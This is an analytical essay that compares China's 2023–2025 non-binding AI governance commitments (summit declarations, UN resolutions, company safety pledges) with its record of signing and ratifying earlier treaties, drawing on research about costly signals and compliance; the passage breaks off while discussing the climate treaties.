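# China's AI declarations, UN resolutions and company commitments, 2023 to 2025, compared with its treaty record

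## What China agreed to between 2023 and 2025

Between November 2023 and February 2025, the Chinese government and Chinese companies agreed to six texts on the safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), none of them legally binding. The government endorsed declarations at two international summits, at Bletchley Park in England and then in Paris. It also backed a US-led resolution in the United Nations General Assembly and led one itself a little over three months later. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of language models, joined a set of company commitments at a summit in Seoul, and seventeen Chinese companies signed a separate set in China in December 2024.

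Did these agreements require China to give anything up, and has it behaved this way before? The second question arises because critics often accuse China of joining agreements early when they demand little and putting off any that would bind it. If that is true of its treaties, its AI record looks like a continuation of the same habit, and if not, the AI record needs another explanation.

### The six texts

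The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of the 28 countries, plus the European Union, that were "represented". It has no signature block, and the governments did not sign anything in the legal sense. China sent a vice minister to Bletchley. Fifteen months later, it sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris as President Xi Jinping's special representative. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group that follows the field, treats this higher rank as a significant rise in diplomatic engagement in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

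Sources differ slightly on how many joined the Paris statement. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, while the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025) referred to China "and around 60 other countries". The United States and Britain did not join, though both had endorsed the Bletchley text.

Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield presented the American resolution to the press on 14 March 2024 on behalf of the United States and 54 co-sponsors, a week before the UN adopted it without a vote (United Nations, 2024). By the day of adoption it had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, so many of them probably joined in the last week. The Chinese resolution started with fewer sponsors. The draft of 25 June 2024 in the records of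 the UN General Assembly lists 28 countries, not including the United States. Six days later it had more than 140 sponsors, and ABC News described the United States as supporting it.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that joined the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the full list in Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI*. More organisations joined later, and Concordia AI counted three Chinese firms among the signatories by early 2025. The domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), covered much more of the Chinese industry. Its first signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. Concordia AI dates the pledge to 24 December 2024, but an English copy gives 1 December, which looks like a placeholder for the month.

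| Date | Text | Who agreed on the Chinese side | Legal status | Who else joined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | The government | Non-binding declaration | 27 other countries, including the United States and Britain, and the European Union; New Zealand in October 2024 | UK government |
| 21 March 2024 | UN resolution 78/265, led by the United States | The government, as a co-sponsor | Recommendation, adopted without a vote | 123 co-sponsors, counting China | ABC News |
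| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Commitments (Frontier AI Safety Commitments) | Zhipu AI, a company | Voluntary company pledge | 15 other companies at the launch, more afterwards | Electronic Specifier |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution 78/311, led by China | The government, as lead sponsor | Recommendation, adopted without a vote | Over 140 sponsors | ABC News |
| 24 December 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | 17 companies | Voluntary company pledge | No foreign company among the first signatories | Concordia AI; China AI Industry Alliance |
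| 11 February 2025 | Paris statement | The government | Non-binding declaration | 57 other countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission; not the United States or Britain | Prime Minister of Canada; RTHK |

### Signing, ratifying and endorsing

Journalists wrote that China "signed" the Paris statement, which is reasonable in everyday English. The word has a narrower meaning in treaty law, and the comparison with China's treaty record requires that narrower meaning.

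A treaty is an agreement between states that creates duties under international law. A state that signs a treaty formally approves its text but is usually not yet bound by its duties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules, requires a state that has signed subject to ratification to refrain in the meantime from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Ratification is the later act by which the signatory accepts the duties as law. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent body of the national legislature, decides on the ratification of important treaties. A state that never signed can accept the same duties in one step, called accession. A treaty normally enters into force only after a set number of states have ratified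 or acceded, so a state that ratifies early may not be bound for years.

A state can sign a treaty, ratify it, and become bound by it on different dates, so the claim that China "joined early" is unclear unless the writer specifies which date they mean.

Governments endorse a non-binding declaration politically, and it creates no legal duty. The Bletchley text has no ratification clause or date of entry into force, and it contains nothing for a parliament to approve. The European Union's 27 governments took less than two days to agree to the endorsement of the Paris statement, whereas each commonly takes months or years to ratify a treaty. On 5 February 2025 the Council of the European Union asked them to answer "YES or NO" on whether the European Commission might "endorse" the statement on the Union's behalf (*Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial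 Intelligence*, 2025). The file is labelled "NBI", for non-binding instrument. All delegations had agreed by the evening of the next day (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). Italy added a note that it would decide later whether to join one of the initiatives in the statement, because it had too few details.

A declaration still has some value, because others can quote it back to a government that has publicly endorsed it. But any consequences of ignoring it would be political, since no court or treaty body enforces it.

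### Why the UN resolutions recommend

The UN Charter lets the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a seat, discuss almost anything and make recommendations to its members. The Assembly can make binding decisions on some of the organisation's own business, above all the budget and what each member pays towards it, but it can only recommend how states should act outside the organisation. Members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Lawyers sometimes use Assembly resolutions as evidence of what states already regard as law, but a resolution that mostly encourages states to act on a new technology is unlikely to be good evidence of that.

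China led UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution has fifteen operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly states what it wants done. The Assembly "calls upon" states or organisations to act in six of them and "encourages" them to act in five. The advice on national AI plans applies only "where appropriate and in line with their national circumstances and priorities". The only request with a date is for the UN Secretary-General to report at the Assembly's eightieth session, within existing resources. Leading the resolution gave China no legal duty that other states didn't also have.

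A state co-sponsors a draft resolution by putting its name to it before adoption. Co-sponsorship is public and voluntary and has no legal effect, but it is more informative than usual when the UN General Assembly adopts a text by consensus, because no votes are counted. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the text passes. The Assembly adopted both AI resolutions this way, and the entry for the American-led one, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), reads "ADOPTED WITHOUT VOTE". Consensus shows only that no state cared enough to object, so the list of sponsors is a better guide to how many of the 193 member states were in favour.

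By this measure, being one of 123 co-sponsors of a UN resolution is a weaker signal than leading the July resolution. China wrote a draft, gathered 27 partners and then brought in more than a hundred others, which took diplomats' time and some bargaining. But the July resolution did not require China to change how it develops or uses AI, and the charge against China is about its willingness to make such changes.

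### Why a company's pledge leaves its government free

Under the Vienna Convention, only a head of state, head of government, foreign minister, or someone who holds formal credentials for the purpose can commit a state to a treaty. A company executive is none of these, so when Zhipu joined the Seoul Commitments, it was making a promise about itself and did not commit China. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* calls the commitments voluntary even for the firms.

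On the final day of the same summit, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to a ministerial statement on severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The law firm Freshfields noted that China was not among them. A Chinese company had joined the summit's company text no more than two days earlier.

The domestic pledge of December 2024 was a company commitment with some state involvement. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which issued it, works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank of the industry ministry. Two of the seventeen signatories, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, belong to state-owned groups. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledge, including the structure of their safety teams and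 the datasets they used for safety evaluations. Concordia AI sees this follow-up as a sign of serious intent, but notes that the pledge has no binding enforcement.

The pledge's closeness to a ministry does not make it an obligation of the Chinese state. The companies wrote of "industry self-regulation", and no foreign government gained a right to demand anything from Beijing. The pledge is evidence of what a ministry's think tank wanted companies to do, but not of whether they did it. A Chinese regulator would still need a law or an order to compel them.

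### The claim under test

The strongest version of the claim is that China joins international arrangements early, when they require no change of conduct, and so gains standing and a say in the drafting. When duties come due, it avoids or postpones them by signing without ratifying, or by negotiating a grace period or an exemption. The claim draws its appeal from cases like the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 and has never ratified. On this view, the AI texts of 2023 to 2025 repeat the first stage, and we should expect the second whenever somebody proposes binding rules for AI. The claim does not require bad faith, because a cautious government that wanted to see how a regime develops before accepting duties would act in much the same way.

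One assertion here is that a state signs early when an agreement requires no change of conduct and has no consequences for ignoring it. The other is that a state avoids or postpones its duties after joining. Either can be true without the other. For example, a state that signs a treaty in its first week and ratifies it within the year signs early but defers nothing, while a state that accedes after two decades with a long grace period joins late and still defers a great deal. Treating the two assertions as one would mean counting every early signature as evidence of evasion, and every delay as evidence of an early signature that required nothing.

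The six AI texts provide little evidence that China commits early and none on whether it defers binding duties. Twenty-eight countries, including Kenya and Switzerland, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the same meeting, and China was one of 123 co-sponsors in March 2024. It clearly went first only with its own resolution. The texts create no duties that China could postpone, so they would look the same whether it meant to accept binding rules on AI at the first opportunity or never to accept any. The same is true of every other government that endorsed them, including Britain and the United States at Bletchley, so endorsing them does not distinguish China from the others.

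## How to tell a cheap commitment from a costly one

An endorsement is informative about a government only if a government with other intentions would probably have withheld it. Suppose that some states would accept limits on AI that cost them something and others would not, and that an observer can't tell which kind a given state is. The observer starts from even odds, a 50% chance that the state is willing. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

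Suppose that half of 200 states are willing, and that 95% of the willing states and 90% of the unwilling ones sign a loose text with no duties in it. Of the 185 signatories, 95 are willing, so learning that a state has signed raises the chance that it is willing from 50% to about 51%. If 70% of the willing states and 10% of the unwilling ones sign a strict text that lets foreign inspectors into data centres, 70 of the 80 signatories are willing, and a signature raises the chance to 87.5%.

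Multiplying the starting odds that the state is willing by the ratio between the two signing rates gives the new odds. That ratio is about 1.06 for the loose text and 7 for the strict one. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that the state was willing would raise it to 21% if the state signed the loose text and to 64% if it signed the strict one.

Signing many loose texts adds little evidence. The Chinese government agreed to four of the six AI texts. If each signature were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, the four together would raise the observer's confidence from 50% to about 55%. They probably wouldn't be independent, because a government that endorsed such texts for prestige would have endorsed all four.

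Refusing a loose text is more informative than signing it. In the example, five willing states and ten unwilling ones decline, so a state that declines has only a one-in-three chance of being willing. Real refusals are harder to interpret because a government may object to the host or to a single paragraph.

Nobody knows these rates for real states, but researchers can examine whether a text, or the process of joining it, contains anything an unwilling government would mind.

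### Why keeping a promise may show little

In the early 1990s several scholars reported that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people had thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that the treaties might have been easy to keep. They compared the scholars to a school board member who wants to show that cuts to the music budget do no harm. She finds that her district's orchestra makes about as few mistakes as the one in a rival district that kept its funding, but she hasn't considered that her orchestra may be playing easier pieces.

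A treaty's difficulty can be measured by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a state would cut its emissions by 5% anyway and promises a 5% cut, it complies fully but the treaty changes nothing. If the same state promises 20% and manages 12%, it breaks the treaty but cuts emissions by seven percentage points more than it would have otherwise. A table of compliance rates would rank the first promise higher, although only the second changed what the state did.

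Downs and colleagues find both agreements that required little change from states and agreements that required a lot. The interim agreement from the first round of US–Soviet strategic arms talks froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The naval treaty that the major powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War was far more ambitious, and states broke it often. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American ones were closer to 36,000.

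Deeper treaties also need stronger penalties, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. In the paper's model, two states start with tariffs of 100%. Under the assumed payoffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold them to a 5% reduction, but even permanent retaliation can't support a reduction of more than about 37%. Oil tanker regulation shows the same connection. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. New rules then required tankers to carry special ballast tanks, which port officials could check. A ship without the right certificate risked detention at about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive.

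This approach depends on knowing what a state would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions at the time of signature or from the earlier trend, and admit that either estimate is crude. It would be cruder for AI, because there is no agreed unit for the safety work that a developer would have done anyway. The scholars they criticise reasonably attribute most breaches to vague wording, limited administrative capacity and economic change, so a missed deadline by China is not by itself evidence of evasion.

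### Obligation, precision and delegation

The legal form of an agreement is easier to observe than its depth. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes legal form with three measures, each a matter of degree.

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. An unconditional duty in a treaty is at the high end, and a text that expressly denies any intent to create legal duties is at the low end.
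- **Precision** is the extent to which a rule specifies what a state must do in given circumstances. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, and "do not drive recklessly" is less so.
- **Delegation** is the authority that states give to outsiders to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. It runs from a forum for negotiation up to a court whose judgments bind the parties.

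An agreement can score high on one measure and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority to anyone outside the parties. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and expressly non-binding. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three measures.

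The measures affect one another. When no outside body has authority over a vague rule, the governments it applies to usually interpret it themselves. If a court has that authority, the court decides what the rule means, so vagueness reduces the governments' discretion. This is why, in the 1998 negotiations on an international criminal court, the United States wanted precise definitions of each crime.

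Binding treaties can also let states limit or escape their duties, even if they ratify without delay. Abbott and colleagues cite the UN climate convention, which requires states to act on greenhouse gases only after taking account of their own development priorities. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. States can often file reservations, which exempt them from particular provisions.

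The three measures do not cover how much a text demands, which Abbott and colleagues leave out on purpose. They rate the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as high on obligation and precision. Downs and colleagues consider the same treaty shallow, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. A state can accept a binding and precise treaty without changing much if it already planned to do what the treaty requires. A cheap commitment is therefore easiest to identify where a text is both low on the three measures and shallow.

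### Do treaties change states or select them?

The best-known statistical dispute on this question is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions with foreigners. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that acceptance made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. She argued that governments put their reputation at risk by making the promise and then tried harder to keep it.

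In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) objects that the states that accepted were different to begin with. Her data cover up to 133 members of the Fund from 1967 to 1997. Among states that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before acceptance. The Fund encouraged this sequence by usually urging members to accept the article once they had removed their restrictions. After adjusting for unmeasured differences such as political will, she found an effect of about 13 points in the first year after a state lifted its restrictions and almost none after that. In her account, the article works mainly as a screen, because reaching acceptance is hard enough to keep out governments that don't intend to comply.

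Simmons and Hopkins (2005) defend Simmons's original result in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argue that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, and that a government which reforms in order to join is already responding to the treaty. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted acceptance almost perfectly, which makes the model's estimates unreliable. When they removed only the correction for selection from her model, the effect one year after a state's last restrictions rose from about 13 points to 16. Most of the gap between 13 and 27 must therefore come from other modelling choices, such as how each model treats time.

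They then matched states that accepted the article with similar states that had not, and estimated an effect of 24 points in the year after acceptance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 43, which includes von Stein's 13. Matching also can't correct for unmeasured differences between the states. In a later review of the field, Simmons herself calls the available methods "highly imperfect".

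The size of the effect is uncertain, but both sides accept that states don't join treaties at random. A result about payments also may not apply to other subjects. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues which found that treaties often fell short of their aims, except in trade and finance.

The screening half of the argument is more useful for China's AI record. The Fund checked a country's conduct before encouraging it to accept the article. The hosts at Bletchley and Paris had no comparable test, so a government could endorse those declarations without changing anything first.

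### Two ways for a signal to be costly

Simmons and von Stein disagree partly about when a government bears the cost of a commitment. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking, or sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. Simmons's account of Article VIII is about tied hands, and von Stein's is closer to sunk costs.

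Neither tied hands nor sunk costs are easy to find in a non-binding AI text. A leader's hands are tied only if people at home would notice a broken promise and could punish the leader for it. Chinese leaders may well face such pressure from within the party or from the public, but outsiders have trouble observing it, so it does little to convince them. Sunk costs are more visible, and China incurred some by sending its vice premier to Paris and doing the diplomatic work on its own UN resolution.

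But accepting a burden is evidence of an intention only if that intention makes a state more willing to accept it. China's diplomatic effort is good evidence that it wanted influence over the discussion. It is poor evidence that China was willing to be bound, because a government that wanted influence but had no intention of accepting limits would have made the same effort. Evidence of willingness to be bound would have to come from a step that such a government would refuse, such as giving foreign inspectors access.

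Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs, which arrive over time, and reducible costs to Fearon's two kinds. In Quek's experiments, each of the four kinds made a signal more credible when the costs were high. A state that funds and staffs an institution year after year pays something like installment costs, although here too one has to ask what the spending signals.

### Why a non-binding text can still have effects

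One argument for taking such texts seriously is that treaties are also hard to enforce. *Treaties and Soft Law Stories, A Reply to Raustiala*, a 2008 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that international law rarely has the possibility of coercion behind it, while domestic law usually does. If most treaties depend on reputation, a declaration that also puts a government's reputation at stake is less different from a treaty than it looks.

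How much reputation is at stake depends on the wording. Another post on the blog, *Formation of Human Rights Treaties, A Response to Alex Geisinger* (2008), uses "reputation" to mean a state's record of keeping its international commitments. A state can damage that record only if others recognise its actions as a breach, which is hard to do when the text is vague. Precise wording is therefore useful even in a commitment that isn't legally binding.

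Non-binding texts sometimes lead to binding ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was aspirational, but states later wrote many of its ideas into a binding covenant on civil and political rights. Abbott and colleagues say that declarations can also shape what states do and expect of each other, until the practice becomes customary law. A government that has endorsed a principle will also find it harder to object when others propose a rule based on it. A cautious government might refuse even a loose text for that reason, so its endorsement is somewhat informative. The ozone agreements moved quickly from a binding but vague convention in 1985 to detailed limits two years later, but other regimes have gone decades without advancing, and a declaration does not guarantee that binding rules will follow.

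Domestic advocates can also give a commitment force. Swaine (2012), reviewing Simmons's book on human rights treaties, notes that she plays down international pressure and stresses how treaties empower local actors. Simmons's evidence concerns binding treaties, which people can sometimes use in court. In China, researchers and officials who already favour stricter rules are more likely to use an AI declaration, by pointing out that their government has endorsed it. That would be a real effect, though hard to trace from outside the country.

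### Four explanations of China's conduct

One criticism is that China endorsed the AI texts because signing them required little of it. On this view, China resembles the unwilling states in the example that sign the loose text.

China may instead have been learning. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston studied China's part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000 in *Social States* (2008). He argues that officials who take part in an institution for years may copy its routines, start to care about their standing in it, and sometimes come to believe in its aims. On this view, signing a commitment that requires little can start a process that later makes more demanding ones acceptable.

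Another possibility is that China mainly wants to write the rules. If so, it would put most of its effort into texts it drafts and bodies it helps run, and it might accept real burdens there that it would refuse elsewhere.

The last explanation is that no binding AI treaty was open for China to sign between 2023 and 2025, so it had no costly commitment to accept or refuse.

| Explanation | What China does with a cheap text | What it does with a costly text | What would count against the explanation |
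|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap signatures | Endorses it, whoever wrote it | Declines, delays ratification or obtains an exemption | Early acceptance of a costly duty with outside checks |
| Gradual learning | Endorses it, and officials later adopt its ideas | Accepts more after years of participation | No movement after many years in the same forum |
| Writing the rules | Prefers its own drafts and may decline those of others | Accepts costs mainly where it shaped the terms | Equal readiness to accept costly texts that others drafted |
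| No binding text to refuse | Endorses it, as most states do | No prediction | A record on cheap texts unlike that of most states |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A foreign ministry might want to write the rules while some of its officials are learning, and the government as a whole might still put off anything demanding. All four explanations are consistent with China endorsing a text that requires little of it, so they all fit much of what happened between 2023 and 2025. They differ mostly on how China would respond to texts that require a lot. For decades, China has had to decide whether to accept, delay or refuse such texts in arms control, trade, human rights and the environment.

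## When China signed, ratified and became bound by earlier treaties

China signed four of the eleven treaties in the table below on the day they opened, and two more within eleven weeks. It signed or acceded to the other five between almost four and almost 32 years after they opened. It has ratified or acceded to nine of the eleven. The two it has only signed, the nuclear test ban treaty and the covenant on civil and political rights, are most of the evidence for the charge that it puts off binding duties.

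Published treaty lists often confuse signature, ratification and entry into force. The University of Macau's *Multilateral Treaties* (2021) gives 24 September 1996 as the date of "Accession/Entry into force" of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for both China and the United States. Both have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, lists the same treaty among those China "has joined". *China*, a web page from the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD), says China ratified the earlier Partial Test Ban Treaty in May 1964. That date almost certainly belongs to the government in Taipei, which held China's UN seat at the time. Beijing opposed the treaty and exploded its first nuclear device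 five months later.

The table's third column shows the time from when the treaty opened for signature to China's signature or accession. The fourth shows the time from signature to the day China deposited its ratification, or to 7 October 2026 if it has not ratified.

| Treaty | Opened | China signed or acceded | China ratified | What China then owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | 19 December 1966 | Signed 27 October 1997 (30.9 years) | 27 March 2001 (3.4 years) | Work towards rights such as health and schooling, and report to a UN committee; a limit on the trade union article |
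| Covenant on civil and political rights | 19 December 1966 | Signed 5 October 1998 (31.8 years) | Not ratified (28.0 years) | Only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, except in Hong Kong and Macau |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | Acceded 9 March 1992 (23.7 years) | Accession was enough | Not help other states to get nuclear weapons, and negotiate on disarmament; it could keep its own |
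| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | Acceded 15 November 1984 (12.6 years) | Accession was enough | Have no biological weapons; no routine inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | 16 September 1987 | Acceded 14 June 1991 (3.7 years) | Accession was enough | Phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, later than rich countries and with funding |
| UN climate convention | 4 June 1992 | Signed 11 June 1992 (7 days) | 5 January 1993 (0.6 years) | Take general measures and report; no numerical limit |
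| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | Signed the same day | 25 April 1997 (4.3 years) | Declare and destroy any weapons and the plants that made them, and admit inspectors |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Signed the same day | Not ratified (30.0 years) | Only a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose |
| Kyoto Protocol | 16 March 1998 | Signed 29 May 1998 (0.2 years) | 30 August 2002 (4.3 years) | Report; no limit on emissions |
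| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | Signed the same day | 3 September 2016 (0.4 years) | Set its own target, renew it every five years and report |
| High seas agreement | 20 September 2023 | Signed the same day | 15 December 2025 (2.2 years) | Assess environmental effects in international waters, and share benefits from marine genetic resources |

### Early signatures came after 1990

China was late to join every treaty in the table that opened before 1990, and it signed every later one within three months. The two groups of treaties do not differ in how much they required. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and China says it has no offensive biological weapons programme, so joining should have required little change. China still waited until November 1984, more than twelve years after the convention opened, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *The Biological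 Weapons Convention* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Biological Overview* notes that past US reports alleged a small offensive programme even after China joined. If those reports were right, joining still required little change in practice, because nobody was checking compliance.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, including China, keep them. It limits what China can sell or give to others, but requires far less of China than of a state that has to give up the bomb altogether. If China signed early whenever a treaty required little of it, it would have joined both treaties much sooner.

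China's general politics explains the timing better. The People's Republic took over China's UN seat only in October 1971, and under Mao it denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly. It began to join international bodies in large numbers after the economic reforms of the late 1970s. The UN seat accounts for only part of the delay, since after taking it the government still took 26 years to sign one human rights covenant and almost 27 to sign the other. The division at 1990 also has exceptions. China signed a convention on inhumane conventional weapons in September 1981, five months after it opened for signature, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008).

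Other countries also sign treaties on the first day. According to the dates in the UN Treaty Collection's *Chapter XXI Law of the Sea*, 67 states, including the United States, and the European Union signed the high seas agreement on its first day, 20 September 2023.

### Signed and left unratified

The test ban treaty is the only one of the eleven treaties that China both signed early and left unratified. Its parties undertake "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text reprinted in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (The Korea Times, 2026). China, the United States, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed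 but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

China could therefore ratify now without bringing the treaty into force, because eight other required states would still not have ratified. This makes its delay harder to justify by the immediate burden of ratifying. China may want to hold back ratification to use in negotiations, or to avoid binding itself before the United States does. It could have either motive even if it never intended to test again.

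The covenant on civil and political rights fits only the second half of the charge, because China left it unratified but did not sign it until almost 32 years after it opened. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported the day after the signing that nobody knew when the legislature would ratify it, and that official media had hinted at reservations on trade unions and the freedom to change residence. Human Rights Watch complained in *China* (2013) that the government had repeatedly promised to ratify the covenant without doing so. The covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macau, where it was in place before China took over, as the UN Human Rights Council's *Tables for UN Compilation on China* (2018) show.

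China ratified the other human rights covenant, on economic, social and cultural rights, within three and a half years of signing it, and attached a statement on the article that protects the right to form and join trade unions. China might have been able to join the civil and political covenant with reservations too, but it has not done so in 28 years. This suggests that it objects to more than a few articles, which is unsurprising because the covenant would require a one-party state to guarantee free expression, assembly and genuine elections.

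Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China* points out that China, as a signatory, still has a duty not to defeat the covenant's purpose. That duty is almost impossible to apply to a promise about political rights. It is much clearer for a promise not to explode nuclear weapons, which a single test would breach.

### Thirty years without a declared test

China carried out its last declared nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day, eight weeks before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. American officials have accused it of secretly conducting tests with very small yields, which are hard to detect from outside the country. China denies this. It has never ratified the treaty, but if its denials are true, it has kept the treaty's main promise, not to test nuclear weapons, for three decades.

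The signature may have contributed, but it is hard to credit because the moratorium came first and China had just finished a series of tests. All five recognised nuclear powers have also stopped announcing tests, although Britain and France have ratified, China and the United States have only signed, and Russia ratified but later withdrew its ratification. Ratification therefore doesn't distinguish the states that stopped from those that continued. The states that have openly tested since September 1996 are India, Pakistan and North Korea. None of them signed, probably because they wanted to test. Von Stein found the same screening effect among members of the International Monetary Fund.

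Each nuclear power might also be holding off only until another resumes testing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in 2026 that any resumption could trigger reciprocal tests, according to The Korea Times. If the nuclear powers are waiting for each other, a Chinese moratorium would last as long as the American one, regardless of what either country had ratified.

China's failure to ratify the nuclear test-ban treaty mainly holds up inspections. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions, but inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. China has cooperated with the network to some degree. *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025), published in Global Times, quotes Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that prepares for the treaty, crediting China with signing on the first day and with progress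 on certification. Global Times is a state newspaper and has good reason to report praise of China.

### The chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence against the charge that China signs agreements because they demand little of it. The convention is binding and precise, and its inspectors can enter industrial plants as well as military ones. China signed it on the first day it was open for signature and ratified it four days before it took effect.

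China had its own reasons to join the convention, which requires Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that stay out, so China, with its large chemical industry, had something to lose by refusing. But the charge is about what China does when duties bind, and the convention's inspections are just as intrusive when a state joins out of self-interest.

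The 4.3-year delay may not reflect hesitation, because China took just as long to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, which put no limit on its emissions. With only two cases, the match could be chance, but it suggests that a slow ratification doesn't prove a treaty imposed a burden on China.

China deposited its ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the high seas agreement after enough other states had ratified to bring each into force. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the chemical convention in October 1996, which fixed the date it would take effect, and China deposited its ratification six months later. Morocco and Sierra Leone took the high seas agreement past the required 60 ratifications on 19 September 2025, so it would enter into force in January, according to UN Geneva's *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025). China's legislature approved ratification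 on 28 October, and the government deposited the instrument on 15 December, according to Xinhua's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification* (2025). The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) said China would be a party from the day the agreement took effect.

In both cases China waited until the treaty was certain to enter into force, then joined in time to be a party from the start. A cautious government would do this to avoid binding itself to a treaty that might fail, while still getting a voice in the first meetings. By waiting, China did not help bring either treaty into force, but it gave up very little and avoided no duties.

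The high seas agreement also has some substance, since it requires countries to assess the environmental impact of planned activities in international waters, according to JURIST's *UN welcomes ratification of ocean biodiversity protection agreement* (2025). This matters to China because it has a very large distant-water fishing fleet, but it is too early to know how China will apply the requirement.

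China has also accepted outside checks under nuclear safeguards. It signed an additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 31 December 1998, and the IAEA lists it as in force from 28 March 2002. China was the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring such a protocol into force, but its status as a nuclear power meant that it accepted much lighter checks than a state without nuclear weapons would have had to accept.

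### Treaties that postponed the duties themselves

The climate treaties fit the first half of the charge best. China was the tenth state to ratify the UN climate convention, by the dates in the UNFCCC's *Status of Ratification of the Convention and Its Kyoto Protocol* (2002). The United States had ratified twelve weeks earlier, and neither country accepted a binding numerical limit on its emissions. The International Trade Centre's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* explains that developing countries had no limits under Kyoto either, however much they emitted, and that they gained from emission-cutting projects that others paid for on their territory. China became the largest host of those projects.

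The Paris Agreement required more, because every party has to set a target, report on it and submit to expert review. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the duty to have a target is high on obligation, but each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. UNFCCC's *China* records that China signed the agreement on the day it opened for signature and ratified it in September 2016, less than five months later.

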